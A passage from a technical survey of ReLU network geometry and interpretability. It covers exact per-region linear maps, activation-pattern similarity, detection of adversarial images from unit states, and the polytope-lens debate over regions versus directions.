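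| Maps kept per digit | One hidden layer | Small convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (original network) | 96.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| 10,000 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |

The network with one hidden layer is close to linear, since one map per digit keeps most of its accuracy. For Inception-v3, a much deeper image classifier, one map per digit is no better than guessing, but ten per digit keep nearly all of the accuracy. However, the procedure picks a cluster using the image's exact map, which is available only after the full network has processed the image. The choice of cluster may therefore already contain much of the answer, so the result doesn't establish that the deep network uses about ten linear rules for each digit. Sattelberg and colleagues offer the clustering only as a tool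 for analysis, and have no way to turn the clusters into a smaller network.

### One unit more or less

Each region also defines a linear subnetwork, made up of the units that are active there. *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks* (2025) builds such subnetworks for individual images, dropping every inactive connection and keeping only the predicted class at the output. Crossing into a neighbouring region generically adds or removes one unit. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) represents this as a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges join regions that differ in one unit.

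The word "circuit" usually means something narrower than the active subnetwork, although some would use it for both. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as a set of components hypothesised to drive a network's behaviour on a task, and researchers often test one by holding everything outside it constant. An active subnetwork requires no hypothesis, but it includes every unit that is on, whether or not the unit matters, and it belongs to one region instead of a task. In a randomly initialised network, an average input turns on about half the units.

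When a single unit turns on, the map's matrix gains the product v·u, where u is the row of coefficients that gives the unit's total as a function of the input, and v is the column of effects that the unit's output has on the network's outputs. In the three-unit network, going from (2, 2.1) to (2, 1.9) turns on h2, for which u = (1, −1) and v = 1. The map's coefficients change from (1, 1) to (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). The output doesn't jump at the boundary, because the unit's total is zero there, but the explanation changes abruptly, from x2 mattering as much as x1 to x2 not mattering at all.

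These changes add up as an input crosses more boundaries. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly this happens in randomly initialised networks. They took networks with a single input variable and 200 units per layer, and computed each network's slope at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted like a random walk, so nearby points had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, and each was almost unrelated to the next.

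They also proved that, for typical pairs of inputs, the correlation between gradients is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers to the output. With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. In residual networks, which add each layer's input back to its output, it falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L with the usual normalisation. "Typical" here means that a quarter of the units in each layer are on for both inputs, as expected if each unit had an independent 50% chance of being on for each input. Inputs in adjacent regions share much more of their activation patterns, so the theorem describes inputs separated by many boundaries.

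Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, so their result doesn't show how unstable a trained network's explanations are. Inception-v3's accuracy fell to chance with one map per digit, which shows that maps vary widely across a data set, but not how much they differ between close neighbours.

### What an exact map leaves unexplained

A linear map that holds only very close to an input describes only the effects of small changes. People asking why a network called something a boot usually want to know what would happen without the heel, and removing the heel takes the image across many region boundaries. The three-unit network has the same problem. At (2, 0.5) the coefficient of x2 is zero, so changing x2 alone has no effect as long as it stays between −1 and 2. But the output rises from 2 to 2.5 if x2 goes up to 2.5, and to 3 if x2 goes down to −2. It would therefore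 be misleading to conclude from the zero coefficient that x2 doesn't matter to the network outside this region.

The maps of large networks are also too big to read. VGG16 takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and scores 1,000 classes, so one region's matrix has about 150 million coefficients, more than the network's 138 million parameters. Drawing a single class's coefficients as an image helps in easy cases. Chu and colleagues could make out the ankle and the heel for boots and bags, but for coats and pullovers the more accurate network's coefficients were cluttered and hard to interpret. Sattelberg and colleagues found that the maps of a one-layer network trained on MNIST resembled idealised digits, while those of ResNet-152 were harder for people to read.

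The map also doesn't explain why training produced it. Every ReLU network has an exact linear map in each region, including a network that has memorised random labels, and OpenBox would explain that network's predictions just as faithfully. Exactness therefore can't distinguish a network that generalises from one that doesn't. Any evidence the maps give about generalisation has to come from comparing them with each other or comparing the regions with the data.

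### Larger regions and averaged maps

Some of these problems shrink if training favours simple maps from the start. When Chu and colleagues constrained the weights of their clothing network to be non-negative and sparse, the coefficients clearly highlighted the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers, while test accuracy fell only from 86.8 to 86.7 per cent. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) aims to make the regions themselves larger. Its algorithm finds a neighbourhood of an input in which the linear map provably stays the same, and training then enlarges that neighbourhood. Both approaches produce a new network that is easier to explain, so they don't help someone who has to account for decisions an existing network has already made.

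Averaging can smooth an explanation without changing the network. SmoothGrad, for instance, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an input, so no single boundary can change the explanation abruptly. But this blends the maps of different regions, which exact maps were meant to avoid. The user also has to choose how widely to spread the noise, and where neighbouring maps differ, their average may not describe any of them.

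### Linear maps of language models

Transformers have no linear regions, but Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, still writes a language model's computation on one particular text as a linear map. He does this by freezing the parts that make the model nonlinear. A Swish unit, for example, computes z · σ(z), where σ(z) is a smooth function between 0 and 1. Golden computes σ(z) for the given text and then treats it as a fixed number. He does the same with the attention weights and with the divisor in the normalisation layers. The rest is linear, and many of these models have no biases, so their maps have no offset. This gives one matrix for each token, a short piece of text that the model treats as a unit. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the products gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token.

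Golden tested models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. The reconstructed vector differed from the real one by about one part in a million at ordinary numerical precision. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports relative errors below 10^−13 at double precision.

Each of these maps holds at only one input. Golden says the matrices differ for every text and would be extremely different even a short distance away in the embedding space. He considers this a minor limitation, since real text is made of discrete tokens and its inputs never fall in the space between them. But it makes the near-perfect reconstruction much less impressive, because infinitely many matrices give the right output for any single non-zero input, whereas the map of a ReLU region has to be right for every input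 in the region.

The frozen map also differs from the gradient, so it doesn't show how the output would respond to a small change in the input. A Swish unit at z = 1 has a frozen coefficient of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, but its slope there is 0.93 because σ(z) increases with z. Similarly, a map with frozen attention weights shows what the model did with the tokens it attended to, but not why it attended to them.

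The better argument for Golden's maps is their internal structure. He split each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength, and found that a few pairs accounted for most of the computation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest pairs in the later layers matched words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden", although early layers were unintelligible and some later matches had no clear link to the prompt. He also took a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer and mixed its output into the processing of unrelated prompts. Llama 3.1 8B then continued a sentence about a trip to Arizona with plans for a hike on the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Golden gives one such steering example for each of three models and calls the results a pilot. They suggest that a matrix carries some of the meaning of the text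 it came from, but they don't show that it can predict what the model would have written without steering.

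## Do similar inputs have similar activation patterns?

A very small change to an image crosses few boundaries, so it barely changes the activation pattern. But two photographs of the same kind of animal can be far apart pixel by pixel. If training still gives them similar patterns, the patterns reflect something the network has learned about its inputs. Testing this requires a baseline, because even a network with random weights gives some pairs of inputs more similar patterns than others.

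### Patterns before training

In one layer of units with random weights and no biases, the probability that a unit's state differs between two inputs is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Each unit switches along a hyperplane through the origin. This hyperplane cuts the plane containing the origin and both inputs in a line that is equally likely to point in any direction. The unit's state differs between the inputs exactly when this line passes between them, and the angle is divided by 180 degrees because a line returns to its starting position after half a turn. Before any learning, inputs 30 degrees apart should therefore differ in one sixth of the units, or about 167 out of 1,000, give or take 12.

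*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves the same rule for a random layer with biases, using the angle between "lifted" inputs, which have an extra coordinate for the bias. If this coordinate is 1 and the biases have the same spread as the weights, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The angle between them falls from 90 to 60 degrees, so the expected share of differing states falls from a half to a third. The extra coordinate matters less when the inputs have larger norms, and *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) includes a formal result to this effect.

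In a deeper random network, the same rule applies at each layer, using the angle between the inputs that layer receives. Wide random ReLU layers shrink these angles. Without biases, two inputs at 90 degrees leave the first layer about 71 degrees apart and the second about 60 degrees apart. The expected share of differing states is therefore 50 per cent in the first layer, 40 per cent in the second and 34 per cent in the third. Patterns grow more alike with depth even without training.

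### A region for almost every example

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, trained hundreds of image classifiers and compared their activation patterns to hash codes, the short labels that computers use to store and look up items. In this comparison, a good code gives each item its own label, with similar labels for similar items.

They defined the redundancy ratio to test the first property. If n examples fall in m activation regions, the ratio is (n − m)/n. It is zero when every example is in a different region, and close to one when many examples share a few regions. For example, in the three-unit network, the inputs (2, 0.5) and (2, 1.9) share the pattern 1 1 1, the inputs (2, 2.1) and (1, 2) share 1 0 1, and (0, 0.5) has 0 0 0. These five examples fall in three regions, so the ratio is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4.

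The ratio was almost zero for five convolutional architectures trained on MNIST and four trained on CIFAR-10. But it was also almost zero for an untrained network with one hidden layer on MNIST, so inputs having their own regions doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The random baseline predicts a ratio this low. Two inputs 30 degrees apart have the same activation pattern across 100 random units with probability (5/6)^100, or about one in 80 million. The 60,000 MNIST training images form 1.8 billion pairs, so even if every pair were this close, only about 20 pairs would share a region.

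Random inputs gave a very different result. When He and colleagues drew points uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the origin and passed them through networks trained on MNIST, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8. They also measured the length of each region along a random direction. Regions around real images were mostly shorter than regions around the random points, and were shorter after 500 passes through the training data than after 10. They proposed that training shrinks the regions near the data and has little effect on distant regions.

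The redundancy figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. He and colleagues treated the two sets of inputs as comparable in scale because they had scaled the image pixels to between 0 and 1. But nearly all the volume of a 784-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so a random point in it is about 1 unit from the origin, while a typical MNIST image scaled this way is about 9 units away. If the ball was Euclidean, the random points were packed much more tightly than the images and would have shared regions more often even if all regions had been the same size.

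### Classifying images from their patterns alone

The second property, similar patterns for similar inputs, is the one that could show learning. He and colleagues tested it by giving the activation patterns to simple classifiers that never saw the images. The nearest-neighbour method gives a test image the label most common among the training images with the closest patterns. K-means sorts the patterns into ten clusters without using labels, but He and colleagues then used the labels to name the clusters, trying all ten digits for each cluster and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. On MNIST, the accuracies were as follows, in per cent:

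| Architecture | Nearest neighbours | K-means |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33 | 99.95 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32 | 98.96 |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49 | 99.66 |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24 | 98.31 |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59 | 69.87 |

Most of these patterns form ten compact clusters that match the digits. The exception is DenseNet-28, whose patterns don't form one cluster per digit. Nearest-neighbour classification still works on them, so they do contain information about the digit.

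Running the same classifiers on the raw pixels would help show how much of this comes from training, but He and colleagues report no such comparison. Both methods are commonly tested on MNIST, though, and on its raw pixels nearest neighbours gets about 97 per cent right, while K-means usually gets between 50 and 60 per cent. The gain for nearest neighbours is therefore only about two percentage points, because images of the same digit are already close together. K-means gains far more, except on DenseNet-28, so it is better evidence that training reorganises the data.

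A comparison with the real-valued outputs of the same units is also missing. The patterns did about as well as the networks' own predictions, which depend on how strongly each unit is on, so discarding the strengths seems to lose little information about the class. But nobody ran nearest neighbours or K-means on both the patterns and the real-valued outputs, so we can't tell whether the on/off states are a better description than the strengths.

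He and colleagues have one baseline, the untrained network, whose patterns classified images poorly. This supports the view that training creates the grouping, but the untrained networks had only 40 to 60 units. With 50 random units, counting those whose states differ between two inputs 30 degrees apart estimates the angle only to within about 10 degrees. More units would make the estimate more precise, so nearest-neighbour classification using the patterns of a very wide untrained layer should be about as accurate as using the angles between the images themselves. The small number of units may therefore explain part of the gap between trained and untrained patterns.

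### Width, training time and data

He and colleagues then varied one factor at a time in fully connected networks. They used one hidden layer of 3 to 100 units for MNIST and five hidden layers of 10 to 200 units each for CIFAR-10.

Wider networks had lower redundancy and more useful patterns. On MNIST the redundancy ratio fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0, partly because wider networks have more possible patterns. Three units allow only eight patterns for 60,000 training images, and 15 units allow only 32,768, so at least 45 per cent of the images are redundant at that width however the network was trained. Classification accuracy rose from about 25 per cent in the narrowest networks to over 90 per cent for nearest neighbours and for logistic regression, which fits a linear formula to the patterns. Accuracy with k-means levelled off at around 70 per cent.

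On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours and logistic regression reached only about 50 per cent, similar to the networks' own test accuracy, so the patterns from a mediocre classifier also separate the classes only moderately well. He and colleagues also report about 70 per cent for K-means. This is hard to believe, because K-means would then beat both of the other methods, which use labels throughout. In their experiments on sample size, K-means reached only about 40 per cent, apparently on the same images.

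Longer training also lowered the redundancy ratio and raised the accuracy. On MNIST, however, the ratio was already near zero before training, so it must have risen early in training before falling. He et al. don't explore this rise, but it would fit the early dip in the number of regions that Hanin and Rolnick saw along lines through the input space of their MNIST networks.

Larger training sets had the same two effects. He and colleagues trained on ten to 60,000 images, fixing the number of weight updates rather than the number of passes through the data. The redundancy ratio fell on both the training and the test images, even though more images should crowd the regions if the partition stays the same. They conclude that the partition became finer faster than the images filled it. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 10 to 45 per cent, and logistic regression accuracy rose from 15 to 45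 per cent.

Giving random labels to 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the MNIST training images weakened both properties somewhat but did not eliminate them. Batch normalisation, gradient clipping and weight decay, which stabilise or restrain training, had smaller effects than width, training time or sample size. He and colleagues also tried to compare these networks with one that had memorised images of pure noise, which would have been more revealing, but training failed. After 500 passes through the data, the network classified only 11.24 per cent of its training images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

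He et al. summarise their results as three regimes. In the under-expressive regime, many examples share regions and classifying examples by their activation patterns works poorly, but more width, training or data reduces the sharing and improves the classification. In the sufficiently-expressive regime, almost no examples share a region, classification is good, and adding more of any of the three hardly changes either. The critically-expressive regime is the transition between them. He et al. place most practical image classifiers in the sufficiently-expressive regime, but they don't know where the thresholds lie, so the regimes can't yet be used to predict how a new network will behave.

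### Which layers do the grouping

The relationship between input similarity and activation patterns is clearer in single layers than in the whole network. In a CIFAR-10 network with five hidden layers of 40 units, almost every image had its own pattern in the first layer, but classifying images by these patterns worked poorly. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and classification improved. Using the last layer's patterns alone worked about as well as using those of all five layers together.

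This explains how a network can give every image its own region and still group images by class. The early layers keep images apart, and two images can share a whole pattern only if they match in those layers too. He and colleagues suggest that gathering the data into fewer regions from layer to layer helps networks generalise. Their evidence shows only that, in one kind of network, the regions become fewer as classification improves. Random layers also make patterns more alike with depth, so only the improvement in classification requires learning. A network that memorises its training images must also bring images with the same label together by its last layer, or its output layer could not separate the classes. Testing whether sharing is connected to generalisation would require comparing networks that fit their training data equally well but differ in test accuracy.

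Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection*, followed the grouping through a larger network. They used ResNet-50, which has 17 ReLU layers with between 100,352 and 802,816 units each, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They took two classes at a time and tried to separate the images layer by layer:

1. Use labelled training images to choose the 1,000 units in the layer whose states are most strongly associated with the class.
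2. For every pair of test images, compute the share of these units that have the same state. This gives a matrix A of similarities.
3. Subtract A from the diagonal matrix of its row sums, and find the eigenvector that belongs to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the result.
4. Put the images with positive entries in this vector in one group, and those with negative entries in the other.

The last two steps, known as Fiedler partitioning, look for a split that leaves few strong similarities between the groups. For 50 images of tench (a freshwater fish) and 50 of thunder snakes, the accuracies in some of the layers were:

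| ReLU layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 52 | 83 | 59 | 90 | 73 | 100 | 99 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. In layer 4, the method put almost every image in the same group, so it got all the snakes right but only 4 per cent of the tench. Accuracy fell several times with depth before jumping from 73 to 100 per cent at layer 15, where the network's final block begins. The method also worked on broader categories. In the last layer, it separated two kinds of fish from two kinds of snake with 99 per cent accuracy, and from two kinds of cat with 99.5 per cent. It was slightly less accurate at separating two similar kinds of snake.

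These are easy tests for a network trained to distinguish all the classes involved. Jamil and colleagues had also used the labels to choose the 1,000 units before the grouping began. The results show that the states of some units in the late layers depend strongly on the class, but not that distances between complete patterns would separate the classes equally well. *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier study of the same network, found that more than 15 per cent of the units in the third ReLU layer were on for every one of 50,000 images, so those units could not help to separate the classes.

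All the architectures in these grouping tests date from 2015 to 2017, and none is a transformer. Black and colleagues clustered the activation patterns of an older image classifier and of GPT-2, but to look for meanings that people could recognise. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes a more recent test, which uses MNIST and a network with three hidden layers of only 16 units each. It models the images of each digit as a normal distribution, works out which activation patterns that distribution makes most likely, and checks how many test images have one of them. The method predicts a class's patterns from its statistics, but the study did not test it on a network of practical size.

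### Distances that mislead

Pattern distance is also an imperfect measure of similarity because it can shrink as inputs move further apart. In a single layer, moving away from an input in a straight line never reduces the Hamming distance, but in deeper networks it can, because units can switch back. In the three-unit network, the pattern at (0, −2) is 0 1 1. At (0, 1.5) the pattern is 1 0 0, which differs from the first in all three units. At (0, 3), further along the same line, it is 1 0 1, which differs from the first in only two. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates a stronger case, in which two regions are closer to each other in Hamming distance than either is to a region lying between them.

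### Telling adversarial images from ordinary ones

In *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, a group at Colorado State University tested whether activation patterns could be used to detect adversarial images. They passed 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images through ResNet-50, along with two sets of altered versions. One set was made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The other was DAmageNet, an existing collection of adversarial images.

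No unit was always on for ordinary images and always off for adversarial ones, or the reverse. So the researchers chose units that were in one state for most ordinary images and the other state for most adversarial images, using a threshold to define "most". They classified a new image as ordinary if at least half of these units were in the state typical of ordinary images. This amounts to measuring the Hamming distance from a short reference pattern.

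With a threshold of 77 per cent, only five units qualified for FGSM, and their vote was correct for 83 per cent of the validation images. With a threshold of 54 per cent, many more units qualified, and their vote was correct for 89.84 per cent of separate test images. For DAmageNet, the best threshold gave an accuracy of 90.81 per cent.

A detector with these error rates would raise far too many false alarms in ordinary use. At the 54 per cent threshold, it flagged 96 per cent of the FGSM images in the validation set, but also about 14 per cent of the ordinary ones. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, about 94 per cent of its alarms would be false.

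It is also unclear whether the detector responds to attacks specifically or to any unusual image, a question the researchers raise. The second ReLU layer supplied the most units for FGSM, and early layers usually respond to fine texture, so the detector may just be responding to the faint noise that the attack adds. Ordinary images with random noise of the same strength would have been a good control. The researchers left other attacks and comparisons with existing detectors to future work, and neither image set came from an attacker trying to evade this detector.

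In their 2023 study, Jamil and colleagues added two more attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini–Wagner. They trained a linear classifier on chosen states from the last ReLU layer and compared it with one trained on 2,048 real-valued activations from just before the output. On 5,000 images from 100 random classes, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Attack | 1,000 states | 2,048 states | 2,048 real values |
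|---|---|---|---|
| DAmageNet | 97.8 | 99.2 | 97.7 |
| FGSM | 93.5 | 98.1 | 96.3 |
| PGD | 91.7 | 97.0 | 90.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8 | 99.2 | 96.2 |
| All together | 95.9 | 97.9 | 94.2 |

Across three image datasets, 2,048 on/off states detected attacks better than 2,048 real-valued activation strengths in 13 of 15 comparisons. At face value, this would mean that the states are more useful than the strengths for detecting attacks, even though they carry less information per unit.

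The published procedure makes these numbers hard to trust. It selects units separately for ordinary and adversarial images, then applies each selection to test images of the same kind. If the selections differ, the first column of the data might represent one unit for ordinary images and another for adversarial ones, and the classifier could use this difference to separate the two groups without detecting anything about the attack. A working detector couldn't choose units this way, because it would need to know in advance whether the image was adversarial.

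The comparison would be uneven even without this problem. The last ReLU layer of ResNet-50 has 100,352 units (2,048 channels at 49 positions in the image), and the 2,048 real values are averages over those positions. The on/off states had an advantage because they were selected from all 100,352 units and kept information about position that averaging removes. Comparing the states and strengths of the same units would show which is more useful.

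Cole (2024), in *Cracking Open the Black Box*, a dissertation from the same group, compared complete patterns without selecting units. She measured the Hamming distance between the patterns of two points on opposite sides of an image, then divided it by the straight-line distance between the points. She did this with ResNet-18 in 50 random directions around each of 6,200 ordinary images and their DAmageNet versions, at distances from 0.001 to 512. Only "faint remnant signals" separated the two kinds of image. Most of the useful information evidently lies in which units change, but the Hamming distance only counts how many do.

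Cole also found that an image's Hamming distance from the original rose steeply at first and then more slowly as the FGSM attack grew stronger. She concluded that regions are smaller around original images than around adversarial ones. But Hamming distance compares only the endpoints, and it misses more crossings when they are farther apart. Around one image, her count per unit of distance fell from between 1,000 and 1,500 at radius 2 to between 405 and 440 at radius 512. We should therefore expect the curve to flatten even if the regions are all of similar size. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting the crossings along the whole path.

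## Are regions a better unit of meaning than directions?

The late layers of a trained image classifier give similar activation patterns to images of the same class. Some researchers go further and treat regions as the network's units of meaning. Most work on interpreting networks looks for meaning in directions instead. A direction is a linear combination of the units in one layer, and is usually assumed to represent a single feature, such as fur. The further an input's activation vector (the list of that layer's outputs) extends along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In their 2022 paper on the "polytope lens", Black and colleagues argue that this picture neglects the network's nonlinearity, and that groups of neighbouring regions might describe the network better.

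### What goes wrong with units and directions

Single units are the simplest place to look for meaning in a network, but many respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to dog noses and to metal poles. A unit in the language model GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. For example, three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose each feature has a unit in the next layer that measures how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three units' values before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The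 negative values are interference from the overlap between directions. The ReLU sets them to zero, whereas a linear layer would pass them on.

The same thresholds make the length of the activation vector matter. If each of the three units has a bias of −0.6 and the first two features are both present at strength 1, the units for those features each total 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so both are off. Doubling the vector keeps its direction but raises each total to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which turns both units on, so later layers receive two features instead of none.

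Black and colleagues saw a similar effect in InceptionV1. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activation vector for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They concluded that a direction keeps its meaning only over a limited range of lengths, and that the theory of features as directions doesn't specify the range.

Some of these changes don't depend on thresholds, though. Suppose again that the three-unit network introduced at the start assigns class A to inputs whose output exceeds 1. The input (1.2, 0.3) gives 0.4, and doubling it to (2.4, 0.6) gives 2.8, so the class changes. Both inputs have the pattern 1 1 1 and share the linear map 2·x1 − 2. The class changes because the offset of −2 stays the same when the input doubles. Even in a purely linear network, classifications are unaffected by the input's scale only if the network has no biases.

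### Groups of neighbouring regions

The polytope lens usually divides a hidden layer's activation space into regions, rather than the input space. The units in that layer and later ones set the boundaries, and the network applies the same linear map to every vector in a region to produce the output. At one late layer of InceptionV1, the activation space has 40,768 dimensions.

There are far too many regions to interpret one by one, so Black and colleagues propose interpreting groups of them. Two regions that share a boundary differ in the state of one unit, so the network should apply similar linear maps in both unless some weights are unusually large. The Hamming distance between two regions' activation patterns should then roughly track the difference between their maps. A network can process two inputs similarly by sending them to nearby regions, and in this account a feature is a group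 of nearby regions with similar maps. Directions are still useful within a single region, because the network is linear there.

The team derived three predictions:

1. A direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning.
2. Boundaries are denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.
3. When an activation vector is scaled up or down, the predicted class changes where the vector crosses many boundaries.

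### Clusters with one meaning

To test the first prediction, the researchers used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points and leaves out scattered ones. They applied it to activation vectors from InceptionV1 and from the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small, with each token of text as one point. They report that most clusters had a single meaning, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA letters or an emotional state.

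Black and colleagues then clustered activation patterns by Hamming distance, which ignores how strongly each unit is on. This also produced meaningful clusters. One in an early layer of GPT-2 grouped "http" with "https", and later layers had clusters for spans of time and for groups of patients in medical trials. They suggest that binary patterns work because each one imposes so many inequalities that it confines the vector to a small part of the space.

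This evidence is informal. The researchers judged the meanings by reading examples, and they don't say how many clusters make up "the majority of clusters" or how many tokens HDBSCAN left out. Some meanings were also vague. For example, they labelled one cluster as words followed by commas, or possibly conjunctive pronouns.

Even a careful count would not be evidence for activation regions in particular. Black and colleagues point out that networks compute roughly smooth functions, so any small enough part of the activation space should have one meaning. That would be true wherever the boundaries were. A better test would check whether clusters that follow the boundaries are more coherent than equally compact clusters that don't.

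Directions also did well as units of meaning. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few recurring directions, to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. For each direction, they took the activation vectors that pointed most nearly along it and checked which pattern clusters those vectors belonged to. Most directions appeared to keep a single meaning, both in GPT-2 and in InceptionV1, whereas they should have changed meaning across region boundaries if meaning depended strongly on the region. Unrelated meanings are therefore a much bigger problem for single units than for well-chosen directions.

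### Boundaries between classes

Superposition is a reason to expect boundaries between features. In the example with three features and no biases, the unit for the second feature is off along the first feature's direction and turns on when the input rotates 30 degrees from there towards the second feature's direction.

To test this in InceptionV1, Black and colleagues compared the activation vectors of pairs of images at a given layer. They divided the Hamming distance between each pair's activation patterns by the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the vectors to get a density. In the trained network, this density was higher for images from different classes than for images from the same class, and the gap was larger in layers closer to the output. The untrained network had no such gap. The effect was highly statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but so small that the researchers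 started the chart's scale at 80 per cent.

Hamming distance undercounts crossings, especially between distant points. Since images from different classes tend to lie further apart, this error probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The opposite problem is that a layer of random units can produce the same kind of gap. Without biases, the expected share of differing states is again θ/180 for two vectors θ degrees apart. If both have length r, the Euclidean distance between them is 2r · sin(θ/2). Dividing the share by the distance gives a density about 10 per cent higher at 90 degrees than at 30. This is because all the boundaries pass through the origin and are closer together near it, and the straight line between two vectors passes closer to the origin when the angle between them is wider.

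Training could therefore raise the measured density between classes just by spreading the classes over wider angles, without placing boundaries between them. This would also explain why the gap grew in later layers, which usually separate classes better. The untrained network is not a sufficient control because it has not learned to separate the classes. Comparing pairs at equal angles would be a better test.

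Black and colleagues also measured density along paths between images, which partly avoids this problem. They moved from one activation vector to another along an arc, which doesn't dip towards the origin as a straight line does, and estimated the local density from 150 random points around each position. Density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed several times, though they describe this trend as relatively weak and the evidence as tentative. In early layers, density also rose around the middle of paths, which they interpret as a sign that the blended vectors no longer resembled those of real images.

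### Scaling a vector up and down

The third prediction was only partly right. The researchers took an image's activation vector at an early layer of InceptionV1, scaled it towards and away from the origin, and recorded the local density of boundaries and the score of each class. They found a dense band of boundaries about halfway to the origin. When they scaled the vector up, the density fell, but the predicted class still changed often. They concluded that boundaries mark only the lower end of the range of lengths over which a direction keeps its meaning.

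Black and colleagues found a similar band in every direction they tried, including directions made of random noise, but not in an untrained network. They are not sure why, but suspect it is related to the fact that most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

Biases alone might be enough to produce the band. In a single layer whose units all have biases of size b, a unit whose weights have a component c along a ray from the origin switches at a distance of b/|c|, if the bias and c have opposite signs. Few units have a component large enough to switch very close to the origin, and units with small components switch far out, where the crossings are spread thinly. If the components follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the density of crossings peaks at a distance of b/(√2 · s). Far beyond the peak, it falls as the inverse square of the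 distance.

With zero biases, the ray would cross no boundaries, so there would be no band. Biases often start at zero, which could explain why the untrained network had no band. It could also explain why its predicted class never changed under scaling, which the researchers attributed to its activations converging on the same output. If so, the band would be evidence that training had changed the biases, but it would be little evidence about meaning. However, this calculation covers only one layer, and the experiment counted boundaries from many.

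The class changes at large scales are easier to explain, because scaling a vector can change its class without moving it across a boundary, as happened between (1.2, 0.3) and (2.4, 0.6). Black and colleagues give the related explanation that large vectors can move a long way even when the maps applied to them differ little.

### Every ReLU network has regions

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected in a comment on the work that any ReLU network divides its input space into regions, even one with random weights. The existence of regions therefore doesn't make them the right level for describing what a network has learned. Supporters would have to show that regions make the network easier to understand than directions do.

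The team had remarked that the polytope lens matters only for what perfectly linear models can't explain. Nanda replied that this conflicted somewhat with his understanding of the case for directions. Researchers who study directions don't assume the network is linear. They look for meaningful directions after each nonlinear step, then try to explain how the next step turns those features into new ones, since a linear function could only recombine the old ones. His example was his own work on a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

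The team had made that remark while answering an earlier question about layer normalisation, which largely removes differences in length between a transformer's activation vectors. They agreed that it could favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions, though they had not studied it much. But they said a network can have both. If all the boundaries pass through the origin, as in the three-feature example without biases, each region is a wedge that extends outwards forever, so knowing the region tells you the approximate direction.

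Black and colleagues' strongest argument for regions is that we can't work out from a list of feature directions what happens when features occur together. In the earlier example of three units with biases of −0.6, the first feature alone at strength 1 gives its unit a total of 0.4, so the unit is on. Adding the second feature at the same strength lowers that total to −0.1 and turns the unit off. In a large layer with many overlapping features, it would be hard to predict such effects without running the network. Black and colleagues therefore expect even a complete dictionary of directions to leave part of the computation unexplained.

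Regions have the opposite weakness, because they don't break down into parts that can be understood separately. Suppose a layer represents 20 features, each of which may be present or absent. Twenty directions can describe every combination, but giving each combination its own group of regions would take 2²⁰ groups, or about a million, and understanding one group might not help us understand another. Black and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing clustering to using a dictionary of features in which only one feature can be active at a time. They suggest looking for features within the activation patterns that can combine. They also say they are not sure whether the benefits of using regions outweigh the drawbacks.

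Sparse autoencoders, now the most common tool for finding features in language models without labels, let features combine by writing each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary is the same everywhere in the activation space, so it does not account for directions whose meaning changes across that space.

### Gaussian regions in language models

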